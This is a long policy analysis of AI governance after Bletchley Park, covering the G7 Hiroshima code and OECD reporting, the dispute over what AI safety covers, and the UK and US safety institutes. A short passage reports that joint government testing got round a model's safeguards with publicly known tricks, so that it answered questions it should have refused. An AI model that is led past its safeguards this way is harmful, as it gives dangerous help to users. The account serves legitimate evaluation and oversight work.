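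These views were compatible because the G7 leaders had let each member put the actions into practice in its own way. The EU could turn them into law and Britain could leave them voluntary, and both would be following the code. That made it easy for Britain to sign, but the code settled none of the members' disagreements over regulation. In December 2023, G7 ministers put the code and an expanded set of principles into a wider framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, by Habuka and Socol de la Osa, describes this framework as the first policy package of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed.

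### Who supports the process

In 2024 Japan set up a "Friends Group" of governments that back the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). By January 2026 the group had grown to 57 countries and one region, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. That is about twice as many countries as agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, though the group does not include China.

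Joining the group commits a government to little. Organisations in 13 member countries, including Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, couldn't take part in the reporting scheme that the G7 had asked the OECD to build, because their governments had not joined or endorsed the required OECD bodies and principles. The researchers recommended opening the scheme to all of them.

### The reporting scheme

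The G7 began work on the monitoring it had promised in 2024, under Italy's presidency. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March, ministers committed to developing a way to track how companies applied the code. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) records that they then gave this task to the OECD. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested a draft, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*.

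The OECD opened the reporting scheme on 7 February 2025, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Organisations answered 39 questions in seven sections, on subjects from testing to labelling. The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, shows which of the code's actions each section covered. The OECD publishes the answers in full but doesn't check them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance with the code.

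The launch formed part of the AI summit in Paris, the third in the series that Britain had begun. A year later, on 17 February 2026, the OECD and Japan promoted the scheme at an event in New Delhi during the fourth summit, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, described the G7 process as "aligned with" the summits. The choice of venues supports this, since the G7 would hardly have kept using the summits to publicise its work if it had been trying to replace them.

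### Which companies reported

The OECD lists 25 reports for 2025, of which nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon took part, as did a preparatory school in South Korea and Japanese companies such as NTT, Fujitsu and SoftBank.

Rachovitsa wrote that many of the reporting companies had also made the Seoul commitments. Only five of the 25 companies that reported in the first year had made them, but those five included several of the most important developers.

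Only five of the nine developers that accepted Sunak's testing agreement at Bletchley Park had reported under the G7 code by the end of November 2026. Meta, Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and Inflection had not. Inflection had supported the code on the day it came out, but by the time reporting began it had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft. The testing agreement was more demanding than the code, but Sunak could put the companies' bosses in a room with several heads of government, where a refusal would have been embarrassing. Failing to fill in the G7's questionnaire attracts little notice.

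No British organisation is listed for either year. Google, which owns DeepMind, reported from the United States, and Britain has few other developers of large general-purpose models. The absence is still a little awkward for Britain, which helped to write the code and whose government had published details of the OECD's pilot.

### What the reports disclosed

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, a summary of the first 20 reports, found that many organisations used red-teaming, and that those with highly capable models had set thresholds for adding safeguards. Larger companies generally had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few outside the largest firms used technical labels such as watermarks.

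OpenAI's report, for example, explains that a model with a "High" capability score needs enough safeguards before the company can release it, and that one with a "Critical" score needs them before the company can develop it further. It also mentions testing by the British and American safety institutes. OpenAI had already published most of this information elsewhere, and the report often links to those earlier documents.

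Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports and found this habit common. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and a third relied heavily on links. Developers described their red-teaming programmes but rarely gave results, such as error rates, that would let an outsider judge whether the programmes worked. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned. The largest developers had the most staff to answer the questions but sometimes gave less specific answers than smaller firms.

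The questions were partly at fault, because many asked only whether an organisation did something. The researchers had no obvious motive to be harsh, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all fund Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study appeared.

### The Canadian and French presidencies

Canada, which chaired the G7 in 2025, gave more attention to the benefits of AI. At their summit that June, the leaders focused on helping small businesses and government departments adopt it.

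The reporting scheme moved in a similar direction under France's presidency in 2026. On 28 May the OECD launched a second version, designed mainly to attract small and medium-sized firms. The new questionnaire separates companies that build models from those that build applications or only use AI, and it covers AI agents (OECD, 2026). More than 50 organisations promised to complete it.

By the end of November, 35 reports had appeared. Ten came from France, which chaired the G7 and had produced none the year before, so the chair seems to have a good deal of influence over who takes part. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic reported again, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro, reported for the first time. Mistral, Amazon and SoftBank had promised reports in May but had not yet published any.

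The leaders wrote the code for developers of "the most advanced" systems, and most of these newcomers don't develop such systems. A metro operator's account of how it manages AI can be useful, but it is little evidence of whether the makers of frontier models are following the code. The OECD's larger total for 2026 therefore doesn't show that the code has gained influence over the companies that worried governments in 2023.

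The French presidency hosted several of those companies' leaders in June. Japan Herald's *Europe pushes AI sovereignty as G7 hosts tech leaders* reported that governments were increasingly concerned about their dependence on American technology. On 20 October G7 digital ministers met online to discuss AI security, and the chair issued a statement on frontier AI. A Japanese news report, Akinai's *G7デジタル相会合* (2026), lists a high-level group of specialists as one option. If the G7 creates this group, it will be doing work much closer to what Sunak wanted from his summit than to reading questionnaires.

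### Did reporting change what companies do?

The best evidence that it did comes from interviews with 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, which the OECD published on its website, describes the results. Many of the companies said that preparing a report had been as valuable as publishing it, because their legal, technical and management teams had to agree on who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues heard much the same.

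This is a real but modest change. A company that knows who is in charge of a safety problem will probably deal with it faster. But the people interviewed had often worked on the reports, and few employees will tell a researcher that weeks of their own work were a waste of time. None of the published findings identifies a model that a company delayed or a safeguard it added because of the code.

Testing became more extensive after 2023. Clifford told MPs that OpenAI had tested GPT-4 largely with its own staff and "a few external contractors", whereas it used more than 100 outside testers for GPT-4o. But the G7 code was only one of several influences on the company's testing. OpenAI had also made promises to the White House, its models had become more capable, and it was by then working with outside testing groups. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, noted that the reporting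 companies emphasised European legislation as an influence on how they governed AI.

Capability thresholds, perhaps the most important safety practice in the developers' reports, are even harder to credit to the code, because the G7 leaders never asked for them. They came from the companies and the British paper, and then from the commitments at Seoul. The OECD's questionnaire recorded the practice after others had persuaded companies to adopt it.

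To show that reporting changed conduct, researchers would need to find a company that admitted to a gap in one year's report and had filled it by the next, preferably with some evidence that it acted because of the report. A second round of reports makes that search possible for the first time. Researchers may still find few such cases, since companies have little reason to admit to gaps in public. Participants at a meeting in Tokyo in 2025 strongly objected to a proposal to score the reports, partly because they feared that rankings would discourage companies from taking part. They may have been right, but without some comparison a careless company risks little by submitting a vague report.

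So far, companies have mostly used the scheme to describe what they were already doing, though it has somewhat improved how they organise the work. The British paper of 27 October achieved less on its own, because Britain never built a public reporting system around it.

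## Harris's London speech and the dispute over what AI safety covers

The G7 leaders' list of AI dangers included discrimination and disinformation as well as biological weapons. Sunak had built his summit mainly around weapons, cyberattacks and the risk that people could lose control of advanced models. In her speech at the American embassy on 1 November, Harris argued that AI safety had to include harms that people were already suffering. If other governments adopted her definition, Britain would not have decided what AI safety meant, even though it hosted the first summit on the subject.

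### The argument of the speech

Harris started by accepting the fears behind the summit. In the White House transcript she describes AI-enabled cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions of people. She calls these threats "profound" and says they "demand global action". She then turned to threats that were already causing harm and that, to many people, "also feel existential". She gave four examples:

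- An elderly man loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm.
- An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs.
- A young father goes to prison, though innocent, because of biased facial recognition.
- People around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-made disinformation.

After each one she asked whether it was not also existential for the man, the woman, the father's family or democracy. She concluded that to define AI safety, governments had to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

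Harris described AI's catastrophic risks more narrowly than Sunak did. Her examples, cyberattacks and biological weapons, both involve people misusing AI. She never mentioned loss of control, one of the two risks on which the British had centred the summit, although her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" is broad enough to include it.

### What the word "existential" adds

Harris argued that governments must act on present harms as well as catastrophic ones. She needed to show only that the present harms are real and serious and that governments can do something about them. She named no one in her four examples and gave no figures, but few people at the summit would have disputed either point. She was not asking anyone to neglect biological weapons. According to the background note that Bilbassy-Charters circulated, she believed that governments could and must deal with "both categories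 of harm".

Nothing in Harris's speech helps a government institute make the hard decision of how to divide a fixed number of staff between studying pathogens and studying biased software.

Harris also used "existential" more broadly than people who study existential risk, who normally mean events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. She applied the word to events that ruin one person's life and, according to the same note, had often asked "existential to whom?" This is a fair point about how people experience harm. A man who loses his health cover may die, and the possibility of a larger disaster gives him no reason to care less about that.

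Harris's use of "existential" for harms to individuals doesn't show that those harms are comparable in size to a disaster that nobody survives. In her sense, a car crash is existential for anyone it kills. There is also a practical reason to keep a separate word for disasters that leave no survivors. A court can free a man who was wrongly imprisoned, and legislators can then change the rules on facial recognition, but nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused human extinction.

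Disinformation is a slightly different case, because a democracy can cease to exist. But Harris's example needed evidence that AI-made falsehoods could bring one down, and she only asked whether they could.

In Harris's defence, people were already using "existential" loosely. A biological attack that killed millions would be among the worst events in history but would still leave billions of people alive. If officials could call that existential, Harris was not the first to stretch the term. Her claim about priorities doesn't depend on how the word is used.

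### The other announcements

Harris spent much of the speech on policy. Besides the American safety institute, she announced:

- **Rules for government.** Draft guidance would make federal agencies assess the effects of AI before using it in areas such as health, policing and immigration, and consult the public.
- **Military AI.** She said 30 countries had joined an American declaration on responsible military use. The White House fact sheet lists 31, including Britain.
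- **Charitable money.** Ten foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, had committed $200 million to work on subjects such as democracy, workers' rights and transparency. Catastrophic risk was not one of the five headings under which they planned to spend it.

The draft rules were her most concrete answer to the harms she had described, but they applied only to federal bodies. They would not have covered a private health insurer with a faulty algorithm or a city police force that arrested the wrong man.

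She also said that without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing and the stability of democracies, and she called for legislation. Sunak had promised six days earlier not to rush into legislating, so the two governments differed more clearly on this than on the meaning of safety.

### Whether she rebuked the summit

Daniels and Manancourt called Harris's remarks on present harms "a gentle rebuke to Sunak's summit" in an article reprinted by the Tech Oversight Project. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Michael Frank similarly thought she had arguably given a more diplomatic version of what the summit's many critics were saying.

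Her words offer some support for this. She told the audience that she would attend Sunak's summit the next day, but that "today, I will speak more broadly". In a note, her office complained of "many voices" that wanted governments to concentrate overwhelmingly on catastrophic threats. White House officials made clear to Politico that she had included the passage on purpose.

Harris had been making this argument for months, mostly to Americans. In July she met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, who told her about scams that used AI to target elderly people, according to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*. The day before the speech, 23 Democratic members of Congress asked her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. They also applauded Britain for including a session on risks to society (Markey and Jacobs, 2023), so even politicians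 who wanted the wider definition did not think Britain had ignored it.

The British government's written definition of AI safety was as broad as Harris's and would cover all four of her examples. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government's introduction for participants, describes AI safety as preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. These harms could be physical, psychological or economic, and could affect anyone from a single person to the whole world.

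The British government then chose to restrict the summit to misuse and loss of control. It said that existing international processes and each country's own policies were the best way to deal with bias, misinformation and mass automation. The disagreement was therefore mostly about what to discuss at a two-day meeting.

The countries that agreed the Bletchley Declaration took a similar approach. They called issues such as fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias "critically important" and affirmed the urgency of addressing them. They then said that "particular safety risks" arose at the frontier, and the future work they set out concerned frontier AI. They also listed "safety" separately from fairness, privacy and bias, whereas Harris treated them all as part of safety. The United States agreed to this wording on the day of her speech, so it evidently didn't consider the difference important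 enough to delay the declaration.

Harris's theme also came up at Bletchley Park that day, where delegates used "existential" in both of the senses that she had. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford University, chaired a session on what might happen as frontier AI became part of everyday life, including its effects on crime, elections and inequality. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which summarises the discussions, records the view that known frontier AI posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". In the session on loss of control, participants used the word in its usual sense and reported that current models "do not present an existential risk".

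The session was only one of four on risks, though, and it dealt with frontier models. The software that matches faces or cancels someone's health cover is usually much more specialised, so it fell outside the summit's main subject. Harris did go further than the British agenda by addressing this kind of software.

By the end of the summit, participants had "expressed a range of views" on which risks should come first, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They also wanted governments to tackle current harms with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks. That is close to Harris's position, but she deserves little credit for it, since delegates were discussing present harms on Wednesday while she was in London. She probably meant to criticise the summit's emphasis, but participants were already receptive to her definition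 of AI safety.

### Clifford's reply

Clifford rejected the idea that the summit had overlooked near-term dangers. At Bletchley Park he told reporters that the difference between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". Companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than existing ones, he said, so the dangers that concerned the summit were near-term as well.

He was right that a grave danger can also be close. But Harris and the civil society groups were mainly contrasting harms that had already happened with harms that experts predicted, and a danger expected in 12 months is still a prediction. It may deserve more attention than a proven harm if it is bad enough, but that requires an argument beyond calling both short-term.

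Clifford made a better case a week later to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. When Clark asked whether unacceptable bias was a safety risk, Clifford said he thought it was. He also described a demonstration that British researchers had given at the summit, in which a model gave less ambitious advice if a user's questions hinted that the user was working class. Clifford said it was "semantics" whether to call this a safety question, since most people in the room agreed that developers had to deal with it.

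Yet at the same hearing he said that one of the big questions the summit left unanswered was whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety issues, and he expected "fierce international debate" about it. Once a government has set up a safety institute and a series of safety summits, the definition of safety affects which models its staff test, who gets an invitation and what companies have to promise.

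### The case for a narrow summit

A short meeting of governments that disagree about much can settle very little, so the host has to choose which topics to cover. Velasco and colleagues argue that a clear scope avoids duplication, attracts participants and makes progress easier. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-damaging chemicals, which they say succeeded partly because it addressed one well-defined problem. They warn that if the summits took on misinformation in general, the discussion would involve a much larger group of technology companies and could stall on older disputes, such as how to regulate social media.

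China's presence strengthens this argument. No government wants terrorists to have help with a biological weapon, but Beijing and Washington disagree on basic questions about surveillance and disinformation, so a summit devoted to those subjects would probably have produced less than the Bletchley Declaration.

Velasco and colleagues also argue that no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI systems. Bias was already on the agenda of the OECD and the Council of Europe, which was negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. Frank pointed out that nine of the countries at Bletchley Park, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria, did not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

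But if Kenya and Nigeria had no seat in the bodies where other governments discussed frontier AI, they were also absent when those bodies discussed bias. They did belong to UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, which had already adopted recommendations on the ethics of AI. The G7 code also covered biological weapons and models that copy themselves, so the claim that the gravest risks had no other forum was true of a group that included China, but not of America's close allies.

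Some supporters of a narrow scope had a stake in it. The paper by Velasco and colleagues, which has many co-authors, including two who worked for Google DeepMind, recommends giving leading AI companies a place in the summits' core discussions. Connections like this made the summit's critics suspicious, though they don't make the argument wrong.

### The case for a wide definition

More than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Sunak on 30 October to call the summit a missed opportunity. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union federations representing tens of millions of workers. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reported their objections that the event was closed, that it concentrated on remote risks, and that the companies responsible for those risks were helping to shape the rules. They wrote that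 for many people the harm was "about being fired from your job by algorithm" or being treated unfairly over a loan because of a postcode.

Twelve of the civil society participants admitted to the summit issued their own statement, CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023). They argued that there was already a decade of evidence of discrimination, privacy breaches and other harms, and that governments knew how to deal with many of them. They wanted enforcement of existing laws, compulsory independent testing, and ways for victims to get redress. They also said that laboratory tests alone could not establish whether a system was safe, because safety depends heavily on who uses the system and on whom.

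In reactions published by the University of Oxford (2023), one academic also asked why, if researchers had already worked out how to address present risks, there was "such a reluctance to take any steps towards hard regulation". Sunak's answer was that governments should understand a technology before they legislate. That argument is much more convincing for the next generation of models than for software that employers had used for years.

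Critics also distrusted the word "frontier". Under the British definition, a model drops out of the category once better models overtake it, even though people may keep using it for years. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called "frontier" a "moving-target term" that kept existing models away from regulation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. The institute warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance.

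That warning went too far, because the British were setting the scope of one summit and explicitly left other harms to other bodies. The attention given to the summit may have taken time and money away from those bodies, but nobody seems to have measured whether it did.

The groups' more promising argument was that work on present harms prepares governments for later ones. The communique said that societies without adequate laws and institutions today would be "underprepared for the problems of tomorrow". This is persuasive for independent testing and legal liability, which would be useful against almost any danger. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, since a regulator can become very good at detecting biased recruitment software without learning anything about pathogens.

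The two camps overlapped. Schaake, who chaired the British session on society, signed the communique. So did the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank that works on extreme risks. Sunak and the signatories used the same phrase in arguing that companies should not mark their own homework. Mian told MPs that the split between groups concerned with present harms and those concerned with existential ones had been "massively oversold".

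Nineteen American organisations thanked Harris for "shifting public attention to these immediate harms" with her speech, in a letter of 10 November published by the Tech Oversight Project (2023). They added the example of a fake recording of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, which had spread widely online. In March 2024 the research group Data & Society (2024) joined civil rights and labour organisations in urging Raimondo to make sure the American institute also dealt with present harms.

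### The scope of the later summits

Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host the next meetings on the understanding that they would be AI safety summits. That understanding held until the Seoul summit in May 2024. There, governments added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy. But frontier AI remained the focus, and the main result was a promise by developers, including the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI, to set thresholds for severe risks. China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration.

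Before the third summit, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, urged France to preserve the series' "niche" as the place where all the major governments, including China, discussed AI safety. France instead called its February 2025 event the AI Action Summit and organised it around five subjects, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists as public-interest AI, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security.

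China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the Americans warned that regulation could hold back innovation. The British government, by then under Labour, complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Britain was objecting that the series of summits it had started had moved away from its original subject, while the new American administration showed little interest in either Sunak's definition of AI safety or Harris's. Days later, the British government renamed its institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Clifford had told MPs that bias was a safety risk.

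India widened the agenda further at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, opens with the principle that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that its seven themes included skills, access to computing resources, scientific discovery and economic growth, and that trustworthy AI shared a theme with energy efficiency. The outlet counted 89 countries and the European Union as supporters, about three times as many as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They included every G7 country, so both Britain and the United States signed this time.

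The declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted, though AI companies endorsed two voluntary ones at the summit, according to Fortune (2026). Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* quoted Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, as saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI." His government could sign a statement about sharing the benefits of AI without changing any policy.

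The wide scope therefore prevailed at the summits, but its supporters did not get what they wanted. Harris and the civil society groups had asked for more harms to be treated as safety issues so that governments would act on them. In Paris and New Delhi, the hosts added development and economic opportunity to the agenda, and safety of any kind got a smaller share of it. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, had signed the communique at Bletchley Park. Its co-executive director, Amba Kak, dismissed the New Delhi declaration as another set of generic voluntary promises.

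The narrow scope survived in national policy. Trump's order of June 2026 concerned models that could carry out cyberattacks, and Britain had told its institute to concentrate on the most serious risks. Supporters of an international meeting with a similar focus still did not have one. In July 2026 Velasco and colleagues observed that the United Nations had set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a forum for the wider questions. That makes it easier to argue that the summits should return to frontier AI, but the host would have to be willing to tell most of the 89 countries that the meeting was no longer mainly about them.

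## The American and British safety institutes: duplication or partnership

The safety institutes kept testing frontier models after the later summits moved on to other subjects. According to the Guardian, some British officials had wanted other governments at the Bletchley Park summit to endorse Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce as the international hub for testing new models. But on the first day, Raimondo told delegates that America would set up its own institute.

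The American institute challenged Britain more directly than Biden's executive order did, because it would do some of the same work as the British institute and be closer to most of the leading developers.

An American institute would undermine Britain's position if Britain hoped to test models on behalf of every friendly government. But Britain needed other governments to have institutes if it wanted to be the best-equipped member of a group that shared methods and results. Sunak called the British institute a "global hub" without explaining which of these roles he meant.

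In the prepared text of her speech, Raimondo committed the United States to a formal partnership between the two institutes. Bloomberg News quoted her as saying "we will compete as nations" when she delivered it, which sounds less friendly, but the prepared text had a similar passage: "Even as nations compete vigorously, we can and must search for global solutions". The quoted line was probably a looser version of this passage, about countries in general, and not a retort to Sunak. In a statement that the UK government published the next day, she said the institutes would work together "in lockstep".

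### The two institutes as announced

The United States announced its institute on 1 November, six days after Sunak had promised a British one and a day before the British institute formally opened. Britain still had a good claim to be first, because its taskforce had been building a team for four months and the Americans had only a plan.

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
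| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Money | £100 million already given to the taskforce, and a promise of investment for the rest of the decade | No budget announced |
| Staff | The taskforce's researchers, already at work | NIST's own experts, with help from a consortium of outside organisations |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
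| Main task | Testing frontier models before and after release | Writing standards and guidance, and providing places to test models |

The British institute was a team of testers whose first job was to prepare test procedures for the powerful models companies expected to release in 2024, including those anyone could download. It would look at risks ranging from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. The government gave it priority access to a £300 million network of supercomputers, including new machines in Bristol and Cambridge.

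The Americans placed more emphasis on measurement and standards, which were NIST's usual work. The Department of Commerce (2023) wanted the institute to help develop standards for testing models and proving where AI-made content came from. The institute would also provide "testing environments" in which researchers could evaluate new dangers. These tasks came largely from the executive order.

NIST planned to rely heavily on outsiders. On 2 November NIST (2023) invited companies, universities and other groups to join a consortium and contribute expertise, data, models or equipment, and gave them a month to apply. The American institute had barely been set up at that point, and it did not have a director until February 2024.

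Both institutes were designed to test AI models, but each government had something the other lacked. Britain had researchers already examining models, and money to pay them. America had a standards agency with a long record of working with industry, and most of the AI companies were subject to its laws.

The developers continued to support Britain's institute after America announced its own. A day after Raimondo spoke, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind welcomed the British institute, as did senior executives at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Such statements are easy to make, so what the companies did over the next three years is better evidence.

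### The memorandum of April 2024

Raimondo and Donelan signed the promised agreement in Washington on 1 April 2024. It was a memorandum of understanding, a document in which governments record what they intend to do without binding themselves in law. In a statement to MPs, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, Donelan listed five joint activities:

- developing a shared approach to evaluating models
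- carrying out at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model
- working together on safety research
- exploring exchanges of staff
- sharing information about the full range of the institutes' work

The commitments were modest. The two institutes would test a publicly accessible model together, which hardly required a formal agreement because anyone can test such a model. They would also share information, but only as far as laws and contracts allowed. That condition mattered because companies gave officials access to unreleased models under agreements that could limit who else saw the results.

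But the memorandum also brought the two institutes' tasks closer together. Donelan told MPs that they would jointly develop international standards for safety testing, a task that had seemed to be America's in November. Raimondo said in the Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* that the partnership would speed up work on "the full spectrum of risks", nearly the same phrase Harris had used in London.

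The partnership produced a useful result within three months. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it said that the British institute had tested the model before release and shared the results with the American institute under the memorandum. The American institute did not sign its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI until August.

### The joint tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models

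In late 2024 the institutes went further than the memorandum required by jointly testing two models before release. NIST lists joint tests of this kind among the American institute's early results.

The institutes began with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and published their findings on 19 November. They examined the model's knowledge of biology, its ability to carry out cyberattacks, its skill at developing software and AI, and how well its safeguards withstood attack.

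Each institute used its own set of challenges for the cyber tests. In a typical challenge, a model must break into deliberately weak software and find a hidden string of text. The American testers used 40 public challenges. The model solved 13 of them (32.5 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent), a difference too small to show which is better.

The British testers used 47 challenges, most of which they had kept private so that developers could not train models on them. At the level the institute called "cybersecurity apprentice", Anthropic's new model solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model 29 per cent. The British results therefore put Anthropic's model ahead of its rivals, but the American results did not. A government relying on only one institute would have been overconfident, so some duplication was worth funding.

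The findings on safeguards were less ambiguous. The American testers used publicly known tricks to get round the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, and it answered questions it should have refused.

The institutes published their tests of OpenAI's o1 model on 18 December. The tests covered the same subjects apart from safeguards. o1 solved 45 per cent of the American set of 40 cyber challenges, compared with 35 per cent for the best of the other models. It solved three code-breaking challenges that none of the others could. On most other tests it did about as well as existing models.

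In both cases the institutes gave the developer their findings before it released the model. The public learned of them four weeks after the release in Anthropic's case and about two weeks after in OpenAI's. Neither institute could have stopped a release. Still, within about a year of the testing agreement at Bletchley Park, the two governments were testing new models together.

### The international network

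At the signing in April 2024, Raimondo predicted that more partnerships like this one would create "a global network of AI safety". At the Seoul summit the following month, governments agreed to set one up. The American Departments of Commerce and State hosted its first meeting in San Francisco that November, a year after Bletchley Park. The United States became the chair, although Britain had opened the first institute.

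They did not keep that position for long. The second Trump administration had little interest in international work on AI safety. It left the American institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

By the end of 2025 the members had dropped "safety" from the group's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the annual review of AISI, the British institute. Britain appears to have coordinated the network since then. A coordinator has no authority over the other members, but it organises their joint work and influences what they discuss. The Americans remained involved, and NIST has publicised the network's list of good practices for evaluating models. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, according to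 a post AISI published that July.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count institutes similar to Britain's in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that they were often set up with British help. Not all follow the British design closely. The European Union, for example, takes part in the network through its AI Office, which enforces a law as well as studying models.

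Other countries have adopted AISI's software more widely than its design. AISI gives away Inspect, a set of tools for testing AI models, and several other national institutes use it, including the American one. This gives Britain practical influence, because governments that use the same software can repeat one another's experiments and compare results, and they have a reason to keep talking to the people who maintain it.

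Canada's institute opened about a year after Britain's. In October 2026 the two countries renewed their partnership and planned to share information on frontier risks, coordinate evaluations and explore staff exchanges, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States covered much the same things.

### New names and narrower missions

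The American institute changed its name in June 2025, four months after the British one. Five days earlier, sources had told Axios that it would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead chose a name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for "censorship and regulations", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also said the centre would ensure commercial AI remained secure, so he was changing its priorities rather than closing it.

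In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which he considered more accurate, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Developers normally use the latter term only for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

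The American institute's mission has changed more than its initials have. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Both institutes are now closer to the agenda Sunak set for Bletchley Park than to the wider one Harris proposed in London, although the American list of examples leaves out loss of control.

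The centre also has two duties that fit awkwardly with a partnership. It is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards. Britain has avoided a dispute over regulation by not passing an AI law, but a dispute over standards could be harder to avoid. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British institute set out plans to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. It named the American centre as one of the authorities it had worked with, and said it was not trying to impose requirements on anyone.

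### The American centre in 2026

The American centre has struggled for money, leaders and influence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. That puts the British budget at around $80 million, although Britain has the smaller AI industry.

The centre's new director left within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The head of NIST has also been acting director since then.

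It did make progress with companies, signing agreements on 5 May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), developers may remove some of a model's safeguards for these tests, which lets officials find out how dangerous the model can be. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in a revised form, a spokesperson told Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

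Then the administration told the centre to take down its announcement of the new agreements. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the White House was still working on an executive order, which Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave the centre no role. Trump instead asked the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design the classified tests and the voluntary scheme for seeing models early. Ilona Cohen, a former lawyer in the Obama administration, said the centre's absence was "hard to ignore".

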